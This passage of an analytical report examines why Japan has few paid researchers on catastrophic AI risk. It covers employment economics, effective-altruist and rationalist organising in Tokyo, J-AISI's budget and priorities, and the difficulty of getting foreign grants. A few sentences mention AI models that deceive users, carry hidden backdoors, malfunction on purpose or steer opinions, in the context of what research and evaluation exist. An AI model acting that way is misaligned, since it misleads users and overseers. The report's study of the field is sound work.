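|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, same pay, generous allowance | ¥1.7m | 0 | ¥2.5m | ¥4.2m |
| Large firm, same pay, allowance starts from zero | ¥1.7m | 0 | ¥9.9m | ¥11.6m |
| As above, after six months without work | ¥1.7m | ¥4.2m | ¥9.9m | ¥15.8m |
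| Small firm, 21% lower pay, no allowance | ¥1.7m | ¥48.5m | ¥21.4m | ¥71.6m |

In every row, the engineer takes ¥4.2 million from the first employer instead of waiting for ¥25.6 million. The second employer's payment depends on how it calculates the allowance. Most large firms award points for rank and years served. If a newcomer earns as many points for a year at a given rank as a veteran does, the second employer pays about ¥18.9 million at 60, and the engineer loses only the penalty for resigning and one year of points. If it pays what the model employee would receive after 22 years of service, the amount is about ¥11.5 million. That is probably too low, because the model employee reaches 22 years at 44 and has a lower rank than most people of 60. The loss is probably between those in the first two rows.

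The lower pay in the last row comes from the ministry's wage survey, in which employees aged 35 to 39 earned ¥386,300 a month in large firms and ¥305,300 in small ones. Over 22 years, a pay cut of that size is far larger than anything else in the table. This assumption is pessimistic, since the engineer could change jobs again, and workers in small firms differ from those in large ones in many other ways.

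The result therefore depends much more on the next job than on the size of the grant. A grant of $80,000 would be around the bottom of the range for entry-level research jobs abroad, and worth about ¥13 million at Koskinen's exchange rate. That would turn the loss in the first row into a gain of ¥2.3 million, but would hardly change the last row. Even a 10% chance of the last outcome instead of the first would add ¥6.7 million to the expected loss.

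An employee who left and came back one step lower on the pay scale would lose little. Rengo (2025), Japan's main trade union confederation, puts the value of one more year of age and service at ¥4,562 a month in firms with at least 1,000 employees. With bonuses, the loss would total about ¥1.7 million by age 60.

(All these sums leave out tax, interest and general pay rises. They also ignore the pension and health contributions that an employer would share and a grant holder may have to pay alone.)

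People who change employers don't seem to earn much less as a result, at least if they join another large firm. Male graduates aged 40 in the surveyed companies had worked there for 14.3 years on average, compared with 18 for someone hired at 22. Some of the difference comes from people who stayed at university longer, but many must have joined in mid-career. Even so, the group's average monthly pay was ¥507,500, almost identical to the model figure of ¥509,900. In manufacturing, it was about 6% below the model figure.

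Some companies also keep in touch with former employees so they can rehire them, as Iwai of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute (2024) describes. A year spent testing language models would probably look good to many employers in 2026, though a year of more speculative research might not.

If the engineer gets back into a large firm without a long search, the loss is roughly six to eighteen months' pay. That is serious for someone with a mortgage, but it isn't unique to Japan. An American engineer who leaves a big technology company for a grant could easily lose more in the first year alone than the ¥4.2 million (about $26,000) in the first row. But the American probably worries less about finding a comparable job afterwards.

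### People with no lifetime job to lose

People outside the lifetime employment system also struggled to find paid work in safety research. Koskinen knows around a dozen people who came to Japan from overseas, did independent safety research for about six months, found no funding and left the field. Koskinen expects the real number to be two to four times as high. Some of these people had completed respected training programmes. The group had already accepted the insecurity that is said to keep Japanese engineers away, so their difficulty suggests that lifetime employment was not the main obstacle.

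Students have no seniority to lose either, yet the student chapters in Koskinen's list also run on volunteers.

Capable people in Japan will turn down large employers for riskier AI start-ups. At a round table held by the Japan Economic Foundation in April 2024, the moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, repeated a common view that lifetime employment and seniority hold back start-ups by keeping people from moving. But Chizuru Suga, an official at the economy and trade ministry, said that AI specialists avoid large companies because they don't get due recognition there, even as those companies complain that they can't find AI talent. According to Suga, these specialists go to start-ups, where they struggle to get the resources a large company would have. Suga wished that some of them could run big divisions of established firms.

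This is one official's impression, without figures, but it fits the industry's shortage of mid-career staff. Start-ups can recruit despite the employment system because they offer a salary and perhaps a share of the profits. A safety organisation with money for three-year contracts could probably recruit some of the same people, but one offering six-month contracts would have trouble recruiting in most countries.

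Insecurity is also not among the five most common reasons Koskinen heard for failed or missing grant applications. It comes up separately, as a conclusion some researchers had reached. Lifetime employment probably keeps some experienced people from trying, and a survey of applicants would miss them. But for almost everyone who has tried, the first obstacle was a shortage of paid posts.

The employment system would matter more if the money arrived. Koskinen's plan for 44 paid jobs in 2027 would need experienced researchers as well as recent graduates, and it includes a reserve to guarantee job security. An engineer in the example above might prefer a promise of three years' pay to a higher salary for one year.

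### Research inside the big companies

Lifetime employment could help the field if someone in management wants the research. A company that rotates its staff can assign an engineer to research catastrophic risk for three years without that person losing seniority, pension or promotion. Firms already lend people to J-AISI on similar terms.

There is little sign that anyone at a large Japanese company researches catastrophic AI risk. The lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contain no team at NTT, NEC, Fujitsu or Sony, and Koskinen's list has no corporate laboratory either. Both lists could miss a few people in a large research division, especially if they publish only internally, but a dedicated team would be harder to miss.

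NTT, the telecommunications group, does AI research closely related to catastrophic risk but does not study the risk itself. Its researchers presented 12 papers at ICML in July 2025, according to NTT Research (2025), compared with 29 from RIKEN's AI centre. Three of NTT's papers came from the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group in Sunnyvale, California, which NTT set up that April.

One of the three concerns knowledge editing, which means changing a language model's internal weights to correct a particular fact. The group found that such an edit also distorts how the model represents other people and things, which damages its recall and reasoning. Another paper deals with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into concepts a person can recognise. These tools were so unstable that their results were hard to rely on, and the researchers proposed a steadier version.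 (The third is about short-term memory in an older type of neural network.)

The first two papers are relevant to removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model, or to catching it planning to deceive its users. NTT presents them as work on accuracy and interpretability, and describes the group's aim as building trust between people and AI, which is AI safety in the broad sense. The papers from NTT's laboratories in Japan include a method for reusing a model's fine-tuning when the underlying model changes, and one on protecting private data in the examples given to a language model. Others are on statistics and optimisation.

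NTT opened its Silicon Valley offices in 2019 to do basic research for the group's worldwide business. They also house laboratories for physics, cryptography and medical data. NTT probably chose the location partly to recruit, since an American subsidiary can pay American salaries and hire senior researchers without fitting them into a Tokyo pay scale. The offices are also close to the universities and companies that do much of the research on large models.

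The Sunnyvale group therefore avoids several of the obstacles that people blame for the shortage in Japan. It works in English, can hire on the American job market, and is within an hour's drive of some of the main organisations in catastrophic AI risk research. Yet none of its three papers at the conference was about catastrophe. One young group is weak evidence, and its interpretability work could still help prevent a catastrophe. But if NTT's managers wanted a team on loss of control, they could set one up there without changing anything about employment in Japan.

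## Effective altruism, rationalists and AI Safety Tokyo

A company like NTT is unlikely to set up a team on loss of control of AI unless somebody raises the subject. In Britain and the United States, those who did mostly came from effective altruism or the rationalist community, two movements that share many members. Japan had very few people from either movement. For several years, a handful of organisers, many of them foreign residents, arranged most of the activity there.

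### What the movements built abroad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later LessWrong, began writing in the early 2000s about why a very capable AI might not share human goals. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, brought a similar argument to a much wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. University student groups then spread these arguments, sometimes with paid organisers. Open Philanthropy offered organisers who weren't undergraduates $60,000 to $95,000 a year, according to a funding proposal by AI Safety Tokyo.

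Training programmes and shared offices came later. Ryan Kidd described some of them in a 2024 talk to ALIGN. Kidd became interested in AI safety during a physics doctorate in Brisbane but found no clear way into the field, so Kidd joined the first round of MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. That round had five trainees. By the time of the talk, MATS had supported 213, and Kidd was helping to run it. Some of its graduates worked at Britain's AI safety institute. Kidd had also co-founded an office for safety groups in London and received $250,000 from Manifund, an online funding platform, to distribute to promising projects. Newcomers in Berkeley or London could find mentoring, office space and funding through people who all knew each other.

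MATS had no trainees from Japan at the time. Ryuichi Maruyama, who hosted the talk, said that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment. Kidd suggested running courses in Japanese, sponsoring researchers and opening a physical office. Some of the courses have since run in Tokyo, but in August 2026 Koskinen described the office as a work in progress.

### Seven people in a country of 120 million

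EA Japan, the national effective altruism group, had about seven active core members in late 2023, according to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*. Two of them were part-time organisers funded by grants from an effective altruism fund. The group held a student conference with about 30 participants in March 2023, and late that year it was helping to set up an AI safety organisation in Japan, probably ALIGN. The group in Hong Kong, a single city, had five core organisers, two of them also on part-time grants, and had put 107 people through its introductory programme since 2020.

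EA Japan's members said they had trouble finding more organisers and raising money after the collapse of FTX. (FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors until it failed in November 2022.)

*EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, gives little help in measuring Japan's share of the movement. Of its respondents, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands. It doesn't discuss Japan, and a Japanese percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. Some small countries rank in the top ten for respondents per head one year and have no respondents the next, because of a difference of one or two people. An organiser who reminds everyone to answer can also inflate a small country's share. If EA Japan's seven core members were the only Japanese respondents and two forgot to answer, Japan's total would fall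 by more than a quarter.

In *Help fund Philosium Tokyo 9 19 2026*, Timofey, Niko and Fumi wrote that by 2026 EA Japan consisted mostly of experienced professionals and lacked young people. The three, all at school or university in Japan, were planning a one-day youth conference in Tokyo that September, with talks on effective altruism, AI safety and animal welfare, and still needed money for the venue and a vegan lunch. The movement recruited heavily among students in Britain and America, so the lack of young people is a bad sign for its growth in Japan, though professionals are more useful to a field that needs experienced researchers soon.

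Tokyo has had about as few rationalists. In 2018 someone with the initials R.M. announced an event called *Rational thinking discussion club*, on human reasoning and AI alignment, and estimated a chance of around 90% that a reader had never come across LessWrong. That August a group called Rationality and Friendly AI in Tokyo introduced itself on LessWrong and promised regular meetups from the autumn. In June 2019 it advertised a Japanese-language workshop about LessWrong and AI safety research.

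Another group, for readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, began meeting monthly in September 2021. According to the invitation *Tokyo Japan ACX Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), its meetings had so far been in English. A Japanese-language meetup followed in autumn 2024, and the blog's readers were still meeting in spring 2026.

### A weekly seminar in Shibuya

Blaine Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. He had worked for four years as a machine-learning engineer, had run reading groups at a European self-driving start-up, and spoke good Japanese. After what he calls light research, he knew of nobody else in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. But the Tokyo rationalists had listed alignment among their topics since 2018, which suggests that interested people were hard to find as well as few.

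In the first year Rogers ran 47 weekly study sessions. Between 4 and 13 people came to each, 7 on average. In all, 52 people attended and 31 of them came back. Attendees included staff from Google, Amazon and Rakuten, academics from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, and visiting independent researchers. Yudkowsky gave a guest lecture. Rogers also spoke about language models to the general public, to undergraduates and to a group of lawyers. He paid for everything himself, at first because of problems with his visa.

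Rogers would have put the chance of getting anyone but his friends to come and stay at about 50%. At the end of the year he reported that at least four mid-career people had become highly engaged effective altruists:

- One was working closely with ALIGN.
- One was considering a move into safety research.
- One was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI labs.
- One had taught a course on AI governance and was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies.

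Only the third was looking for a salaried job at a lab, and Japan had no such team to join. If that person succeeded, the group's work would probably have added a researcher in another country.

AI Safety Tokyo lists 29 members and guests on its website. Four have Japanese names, which is a poor guide to nationality but fits the other evidence that most participants are foreign. The list includes people at Google, Amazon Web Services, Rakuten's research institute and several start-ups, but nobody at NTT, NEC, Fujitsu or Sony. Lifetime employment could explain the absence of engineers from those four companies, but so could the fact that the seminar is in English.

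Many of the people on the list held more than one role. Harold Godsoe, the lawyer who wanted more practical arguments about AI risk, was a founding member and also chaired Tokyo's rationalist community. Luis Costigan founded EA Japan. Masayuki "Moon" Nagai was one of EA Japan's two paid organisers and ran an online alignment study group in Japanese. The seminar and the rationalists also held a joint session. A few people leaving Tokyo could therefore weaken several groups at once.

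Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024. In Taiwan, an effective altruism group with regular reading sessions had stopped meeting after its leaders left to study or work abroad, but in Tokyo others took over AI Safety Tokyo and kept it going. Its seminars still drew about seven people, though by 2025 the plan was to hold them only monthly. Of the 54 people who first attended after the first year, 16 (30%) returned, compared with 60% of those who first attended in the first year. This may not mean that later newcomers liked the seminars less, since fewer meetings also gave them fewer chances to return.

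### From Odaiba to Oxford

The group's largest project was the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), which it ran with Noeon Research, an AI company that employs Rogers. The first conference took place in Tokyo's Odaiba district on 5 and 6 April 2024, with 18 talks and 105 people attending in person. Speakers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several American and British safety organisations, and one came from Araya in Tokyo. The sponsors were Noeon and Reaktor Japan, a company where Koskinen worked as an engineer. EA Japan helped with translation.

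One aim of the Tokyo conference was to show Japanese researchers how people do technical safety research. But according to *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers, and although most lived in Japan, most were not Japanese nationals. The organisers had translated the website and press releases and written to many Japanese universities, but live interpretation cost too much.

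The organisers offer two explanations. Japanese speakers may have stayed away from an event in English, or AI safety may be so much more popular in the West that Japan's migrants, about 2% of the population, include more interested people than the other 98%. If half of the attendees who lived in Japan were foreign, a foreign resident was 49 times as likely to attend as a Japanese one. Some of that gap comes from the language and some from the many foreign engineers at Tokyo technology companies, but both effects would have to be very large to account for all of it.

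In a feedback survey with 68 responses, 45% said they had met a new research collaborator at the conference. At least 70% of the speakers thought the trip was worth their time, counting those who didn't answer as saying no. That was an improvement on the 2023 Tokyo conference, which participants who already knew about alignment had not found very useful.

The second TAIS, on 12 April 2025, was much smaller in scope, with two workshops in one afternoon. Ryota Kanai of Araya led one on consciousness in AI, and Adam Gleave of the American safety organisation FAR.AI led one on securing advanced AI. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), the event page, lists 169 participants for a room with 120 seats, so some probably signed up and didn't come. Rogers was still one of the two hosts, months after leaving the country.

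In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon ran it on 14 May in a hall with room for 300 people. MATS sponsored it. None of the eight speakers announced in *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* worked at a Japanese institution. Rogers moderated a panel for Noeon.

Koskinen blames the move on money, arguing that the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it in Oxford, but Tokyo had no funded groups that could keep it. That may be right, but the organisers' ties to Britain may also have played a part, since Rogers lived there by then and Noeon had a British subsidiary. Several people who came in 2024 had also warned that the flight, the jet lag or the cost might keep them from returning. If AI Safety Tokyo had employed even one full-time organiser, it could at least have held its own conference.

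### Would it have started without them?

Nearly every early activity in Japan that dealt with catastrophic AI risk had some link to effective altruism or the rationalists.

| Year | Activity | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rationality and Friendly AI in Tokyo | LessWrong readers founded it |
| 2019 | Workshop in Japanese on AI safety research | the same group |
| 2023 | AI Safety Tokyo | a founding member chaired the rationalist community |
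| 2023 | Japan Alignment Conference | a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2023 | Alignment study group in Japanese | an EA Japan organiser ran it |
| 2023–24 | ALIGN | one of Rogers's recruits worked closely with it |
| 2024 | First TAIS | AI Safety Tokyo ran it and EA Japan translated |

ALIGN has the weakest link to effective altruism and the rationalists. Its founders were established Japanese academics with their own reasons for taking up the subject, although Takahashi lists Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, as its external adviser. Other exceptions were a special session on alignment at a 2023 conference on artificial life and the talks on alignment that bioshok3, a Japanese commentator on Twitter, gave to a research group on general AI.

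The table is good evidence that these movements started the field in Japan, but it would look much the same if they had only arrived first in a field that would have formed anyway. For years, almost anyone who knew the arguments had learned them from LessWrong, from Bostrom or from someone who had read them, so almost any organiser would have had some connection to these movements. ChatGPT also came out less than two months before AI Safety Tokyo began, and Rogers credits language models with making safety a worldwide priority that year. Some group would probably have formed in Tokyo in 2023 or 2024 without him, though it might have met less often and talked more about chatbot errors than about extinction.

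Worldwide, the field depends less on these movements than it once did. In the tally of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had such a link, or 16%. Papers without one rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth.

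The movements' own share is smaller still, because the list of organisations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The method misses about a tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for this would add only one or two percentage points. A professor in Osaka can now read safety papers at the same conferences as everyone else and start writing them without meeting an effective altruist. This may already be happening, since Japan's yearly output of broad safety articles more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, while EA Japan was tiny.

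Most of these conference papers, however, are not about catastrophe. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, nearly half concern interpretability or ways of training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, 9 about controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and 3 about biological risk. Much of the work on those subjects appears in reports and forum posts, which the tally leaves out and where the two movements probably still matter a great deal. Acknowledgements also don't show where an author got an idea. The figures therefore weaken the explanation more for AI safety broadly than for research on catastrophic AI risk, where Japan's shortage is clearest.

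Developments in Tokyo since late 2024 also count against a strict version of the explanation. If activity there depended on a few organisers, it should have dropped after Rogers, the best-known one, left. The conference did shrink and then leave Tokyo, but other groups grew. By August 2026 the city had enough other organisers to sustain activity without Rogers, and Koskinen counts about 80 events in the preceding year.

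### Weak because of English, or for other reasons?

If effective altruism is weak in Japan only because its literature is in English, then its weakness is one of the ways the language barrier limits research, not a separate explanation for the shortage.

There is some evidence that a shortage of material in Japanese kept these groups small. Elsey and Moss note that most writing on effective altruism has been in English, and suggest that people in English-speaking countries therefore joined earlier. EA Japan did not have the complete handbook in Japanese until 2023, more than a decade after the movement took its name. But the rationalists had offered a workshop in Japanese in 2019, and it led to no lasting regular meetings. The translated handbook had also not brought in many students after three years.

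Two members of AI Safety Tokyo doubt that translation is the problem. Replying to a forum post that offered machine-translated introductions, one of them, Domenic, argued that Japanese readers already have unlimited machine translation in their browsers, and that posting machine translations for them signals how little effort the translator is willing to make. Domenic thought careful human translations might help. The other member agreed and said that nobody had tried to explain why British and American views on AI were relevant in Japan (*The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*). Both regularly attend an English-language seminar, so they may underestimate how tiring it is to read translated forum posts. But their point about relevance is hard to dismiss, because even a fluent translation of an argument about American labs doesn't explain why it matters in Japan.

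Japan's distance from Berkeley and London explains less than it seems to. Australia is farther from both, yet it had 3.9% of the survey's respondents, and Kidd came from Brisbane. Koskinen has also spoken to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in the United States or London. Australians do speak English, however, so they can join a foreign network online before they travel.

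Money may matter as much as language or distance. The two part-time organisers at EA Japan depended on a foreign grant, and Rogers on his own savings. Funders know few people in a small movement, so they give it few grants, and without grants nobody can organise full-time. Language and distance may have kept the movement small at the start, but this cycle could keep it small even after both barriers are gone. If so, paying two or three full-time organisers would help the movement more than further translation.

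### Where the newer groups came from

TARA, a Saturday course in technical AI safety, came to Tokyo from abroad. Its founder had co-founded AI Safety Australia and New Zealand and sat on an advisory board of Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. TARA accepted about 75 people across six cities in Asia and Australia for its first round of 2026, and Tokyo was one of the cities that still had places. For the second round, it was considering twelve cities and planned to run the course where demand was strongest. Tokyo therefore gets a tested course without having to develop its own, but could lose it if too few people apply.

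Koskinen doesn't name the founders of Shiba AI Lab or AGI Hub, so their links to the older networks are harder to trace. Shiba AI Lab has at least one clear connection through the engineer who wrote *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, who does research with the lab and teaches the ARENA curriculum to more than 20 students in Tokyo. The engineer shares the main ideas of effective altruism and has taken nearly every course from BlueDot, a British training organisation with roots in that movement. The engineer also works at Citadel AI, a Tokyo company under contract to J-AISI, and one of Citadel's co-founders is on AI Safety Tokyo's list. These networks therefore have an indirect link to the government institute, through a contractor.

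AGI Hub presents extinction risk to the Japanese public rather than to engineers who already read LessWrong. If it succeeds, people may take up the subject without first getting involved in effective altruism or the rationalist movement.

New groups and courses can train people faster than Japan can employ them. Across the whole programme, TARA followed the careers of 15 people who finished in 2025, and nine of them had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year, according to *Zac Broeren's quick takes*. A graduate in Tokyo has almost no local AI safety employer to apply to outside J-AISI, and would probably have to look for a job abroad, or for a foreign grant to stay in Japan.

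## Who pays: foreign grants and the Japan AI Safety Institute

The two main sources of salaries for research on catastrophic AI risk in Japan are the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and foreign grant-makers. J-AISI had far more money in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the independent groups on Koskinen's list still had almost no money.

The new money comes from supplementary budgets, which Japanese governments pass partway through the year. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office (内閣府) paper on strengthening the institute, lists ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) for J-AISI in fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) for its expansion in fiscal 2025. Koskinen's figures match, but the ¥8.8 billion needs some explanation.

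### Where the ¥8.8 billion goes

J-AISI must spend the ¥8.8 billion on specific projects. Part of it goes to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. Other parts fund methods of checking what AI models write in Japanese, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and preparations for testing frontier models.

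The trade ministry (経済産業省) traces what seems to be one share of this money in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The Cabinet Office transfers it to the ministry, which passes it to the agency that houses J-AISI, and the agency contracts with private companies. By March 2027 the ministry wants one guide to AI agents, one tool for assessing their risks, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. It wants these products because it expects companies that trust AI to invest more in it.

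A volunteer group could hardly compete for such a contract, and J-AISI has no grant programme. According to Koskinen, nobody outside J-AISI's industry partners can use its budget, and its reporting duties make small payments a lot of work. People from the independent groups have asked J-AISI for money without success.

In the same paper, Cabinet Office officials describe another way to spend public money on safety. The British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of about ¥3 billion, in July 2025. The officials don't propose a similar fund for Japan.

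Other public money is also hard for these groups to get. GENIAC, a trade ministry programme that began in February 2024, helps developers pay for the computing power to build large AI models. According to slides from AIST (2025), it covers half the cloud bill for large companies and a fixed sum for small firms and start-ups. It wouldn't pay the salary of an independent researcher who wants to study a model somebody else built.

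The education ministry pays for some safety research. The Cabinet Office's list of AI spending for fiscal 2025 includes ¥820 million for a research centre on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. The fiscal 2026 request for this research was ¥2.79 billion. Some of that work may help with alignment, but to take part, a researcher would have to get a job at the institution that receives the money.

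### An institute inside an agency

J-AISI has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and is not a separate government agency. The IPA belongs to the trade ministry and also answers to the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part in J-AISI's work. The Cabinet Office runs the meetings that set policy, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director discusses projects.

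In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly. It also has trouble hiring, because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what it can pay them.

J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings (J-AISI, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, 2026). Koskinen argues that leaders with a second job at a large technology company have too little time for the institute and may put their main employer first. An insurer probably has less interest in fast AI development than a technology company, but Koskinen's concern about time applies to Murakami too.

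Companies and ministries lend J-AISI much of its staff. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for 13 more people, each for one or two years:

- five to write safety guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, manage data quality and plan AI certification
- three to run the organisation
- three for AI security and national security
- one to work with institutes abroad
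- one to survey how people in Japan use AI, including improper uses

The three security posts are the most closely related to catastrophic risk. An official with no background in AI could spend much of a one-year secondment learning the subject before returning to their ministry.

Official documents confirm Koskinen's count of 31 staff in April 2026 and the target of 200, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set on 19 December 2025. But the Cabinet Office's roadmap includes only 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200. No count since April seems to be public, so it's unclear whether J-AISI has come close to 60.

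### What J-AISI means by safety

J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain privacy, security and transparency, as well as "safety and fairness" to reduce the risks that AI poses to society. These risks can be physical, psychological or economic. The definition allows for work on catastrophe, since a pandemic started with the help of AI would count as physical harm, but it doesn't give such work priority.

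The work is mostly about everyday risks. Recent publications include a framework for responding to AI incidents and a handbook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects at the five partner bodies. The National Institute of Informatics wrote 1,800 question-and-answer pairs in Japanese to teach a model how to respond to risky requests, such as questions about methods of torture. Another institute built a tool that checks a model's statements against the web, and RIKEN tested software that helps people notice bias in their own decisions. None of the 20 project titles mentions loss of control or weapons.

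The Cabinet Office concluded in its April paper that J-AISI, unlike its main foreign counterparts, couldn't build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. Under its own name, J-AISI had given other countries a dataset that the National Institute of Informatics made and had published a testing tool that NEC and others built under contract. It had not examined whether models contain hidden backdoors, malfunction on purpose or steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and said the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

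This supports Koskinen's criticism, and it comes from an office whose only possible reason to make J-AISI look bad was that it was arguing for a bigger institute. Koskinen does give J-AISI some credit for making Japan a neutral party in Asian and international discussions of AI safety.

### The easiest country in which to develop AI

J-AISI's priorities follow from a government policy that treats too little AI as a bigger problem than too much. In *AISIの活動紹介* (2026), Murakami says the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. *AISIへの期待* (2026), a talk by the Cabinet Office official Daichi Saito on what the government expects of J-AISI, opens with slides on how far behind Japan is. Only 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Private investment in AI was $0.93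 billion, less than a hundredth of the American figure.

For an institute with this purpose, safety is mainly a way to make companies and the public comfortable with AI. Guides and certificates help with that, but research into whether more capable systems could escape human control might worry people, especially if the researchers concluded that companies should slow down.

The AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, fits the same policy. Under Article 16, the government investigates harmful uses of AI and advises companies, and J-AISI is to provide technical help on matters such as deepfakes, copyright and discrimination in hiring. Article 18 is the basis for the AI Basic Plan. When Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for science policy, outlined the policy in July 2025, the risks he listed were crime, leaks of confidential data, cyberattacks, false information, copyright, and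 effects on jobs and education.

The budgets show the same priorities. The government's AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, of which ¥455.9 billion is for building AI and ¥43.8 billion for using it. That leaves about ¥3 billion, or 0.6%, for everything else, including making AI trustworthy. (The total omits programmes whose AI spending the government couldn't separate out, and J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion came from the previous year's supplementary budget.)

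### Biological weapons on the roadmap

The official plans nevertheless include catastrophic risks. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to set up an environment for testing AI models and then assess whether people could misuse them to make chemical or biological weapons. The same list of risks includes deepfakes and copyright infringement. In December 2025, the governing Liberal Democratic Party went further and proposed that developers around the world ask J-AISI to test frontier models before release. The party also wanted to let the institute pay specialists more than civil servants earn.

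A small team at J-AISI would greatly increase the number of people working in this field. Ten people working full-time on weapons and loss of control would be four times as many as the paid staff in all of Koskinen's independent groups.

J-AISI took several steps in this direction in 2026. By July it had replaced its six teams with three groups, including one for evaluation research and one for safety verification. It also took over JAI-Trust, a project in which AI developers and researchers write safety benchmarks together. *JAI-Trust* (Satoshi Sekine, 2026) reports that about 60 people came to the project's first meeting in autumn 2025. The Tokyo research engineer whose employer works for J-AISI describes a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for evaluating frontier models, including future ones as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

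On 8 and 9 October, J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart held their first joint technical workshop, attended by 30 people, according to Akinai's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). A week later NICT, a communications research institute that partners with J-AISI, announced a platform that will continually test generative AI with awkward questions. NICT is developing it with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet, and they hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026).

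J-AISI has tested AI models in joint exercises with other countries' institutes, some of them in several languages, but the exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. As of early December, it seems to have published no evaluation of a frontier model. Its memorandum with Anthropic covers sharing information about evaluations and developing tools for them, but the cooperation the two sides list doesn't include a promise to let J-AISI test new models before release.

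More money may be coming. The Cabinet Office's fiscal 2027 budget request includes ¥100.9 billion for AI designed for particular industries, part of which would pay for assessing the safety and risks of high-performance AI. Takaichi also wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). If J-AISI's funding moves into the regular budget, the institute could plan further ahead and offer longer-term jobs.

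### Applying from Tokyo

That leaves foreign grants for anyone who wants to work outside the government. When Koskinen asked people why they didn't have one, the most common answer was that applying takes too long. Getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours, spread over many months. Two hundred hours is 10% of a 2,000-hour working year, or a fifth of the working time that a six-month grant funds.

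The second most common answer was that the odds looked poor. People expected to need ten or more applications to find out whether anyone was interested, so they didn't apply. Many knew only two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), and some didn't know that foreigners paid for such work. Others had no clear plan yet, often because they were volunteers with little time to make one.

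The last of the five common reasons is legal. Visa, tax or banking problems prevent some people from receiving foreign grants, and Japan has no organisation that could take the money and pass it on to them. This probably affects foreign residents most, since their visas may limit how they earn a living. It matters because many people in AI Safety Tokyo are foreign.

People close to Koskinen sent 20 to 25 grant applications in the first part of 2026, and only tiny ones for event venues succeeded. If 15 to 20 of the applications asked for salaries and each had a one-in-five chance, all of them would fail only 1% to 4% of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, they would all fail 12% to 21% of the time. So the odds of getting a salary funded were probably low, although the applications weren't independent if the same few people wrote them for the same few funders.

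Low odds of funding don't prove that funders overlook Japan. Koskinen hopes funders will be aware of the country by the time money is "less scarce", for example after Anthropic sells shares to the public, which suggests that applicants elsewhere were struggling too. Without the success rate of similar applicants in another country, such as Australia, we can't tell how much of the problem is specific to Japan.

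Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on applicants' behalf and share out the money. Twenty people applying to five funders each would write 100 applications, but the total would fall to 25 if each person wrote one to the non-profit and it wrote one to each funder. The non-profit would know the applicants, could help them improve their plans, and would be the missing legal recipient in Japan. Volunteers had started on the paperwork by August.

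The plan has risks. Foreign funders who turn down the non-profit would in effect turn down everyone at once. The non-profit would also have to choose among roughly a hundred people, many of whom know each other, so its decisions could easily look like favouritism. But a Japanese recipient would solve a problem that better grant writing cannot, and it seems worth having even if people also keep applying on their own.

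### The $2.1 million gap

Koskinen estimates that the independent groups need about $2.1 million more in 2027. This is the total gap between the budgets the groups expect and the budgets that would let them do their best work. The money would raise the number of paid jobs from 2.5 to 44, with about 35 in research and 10 in support. That is more than the 16 to 30 FTE that would match Japan's share of AI research.

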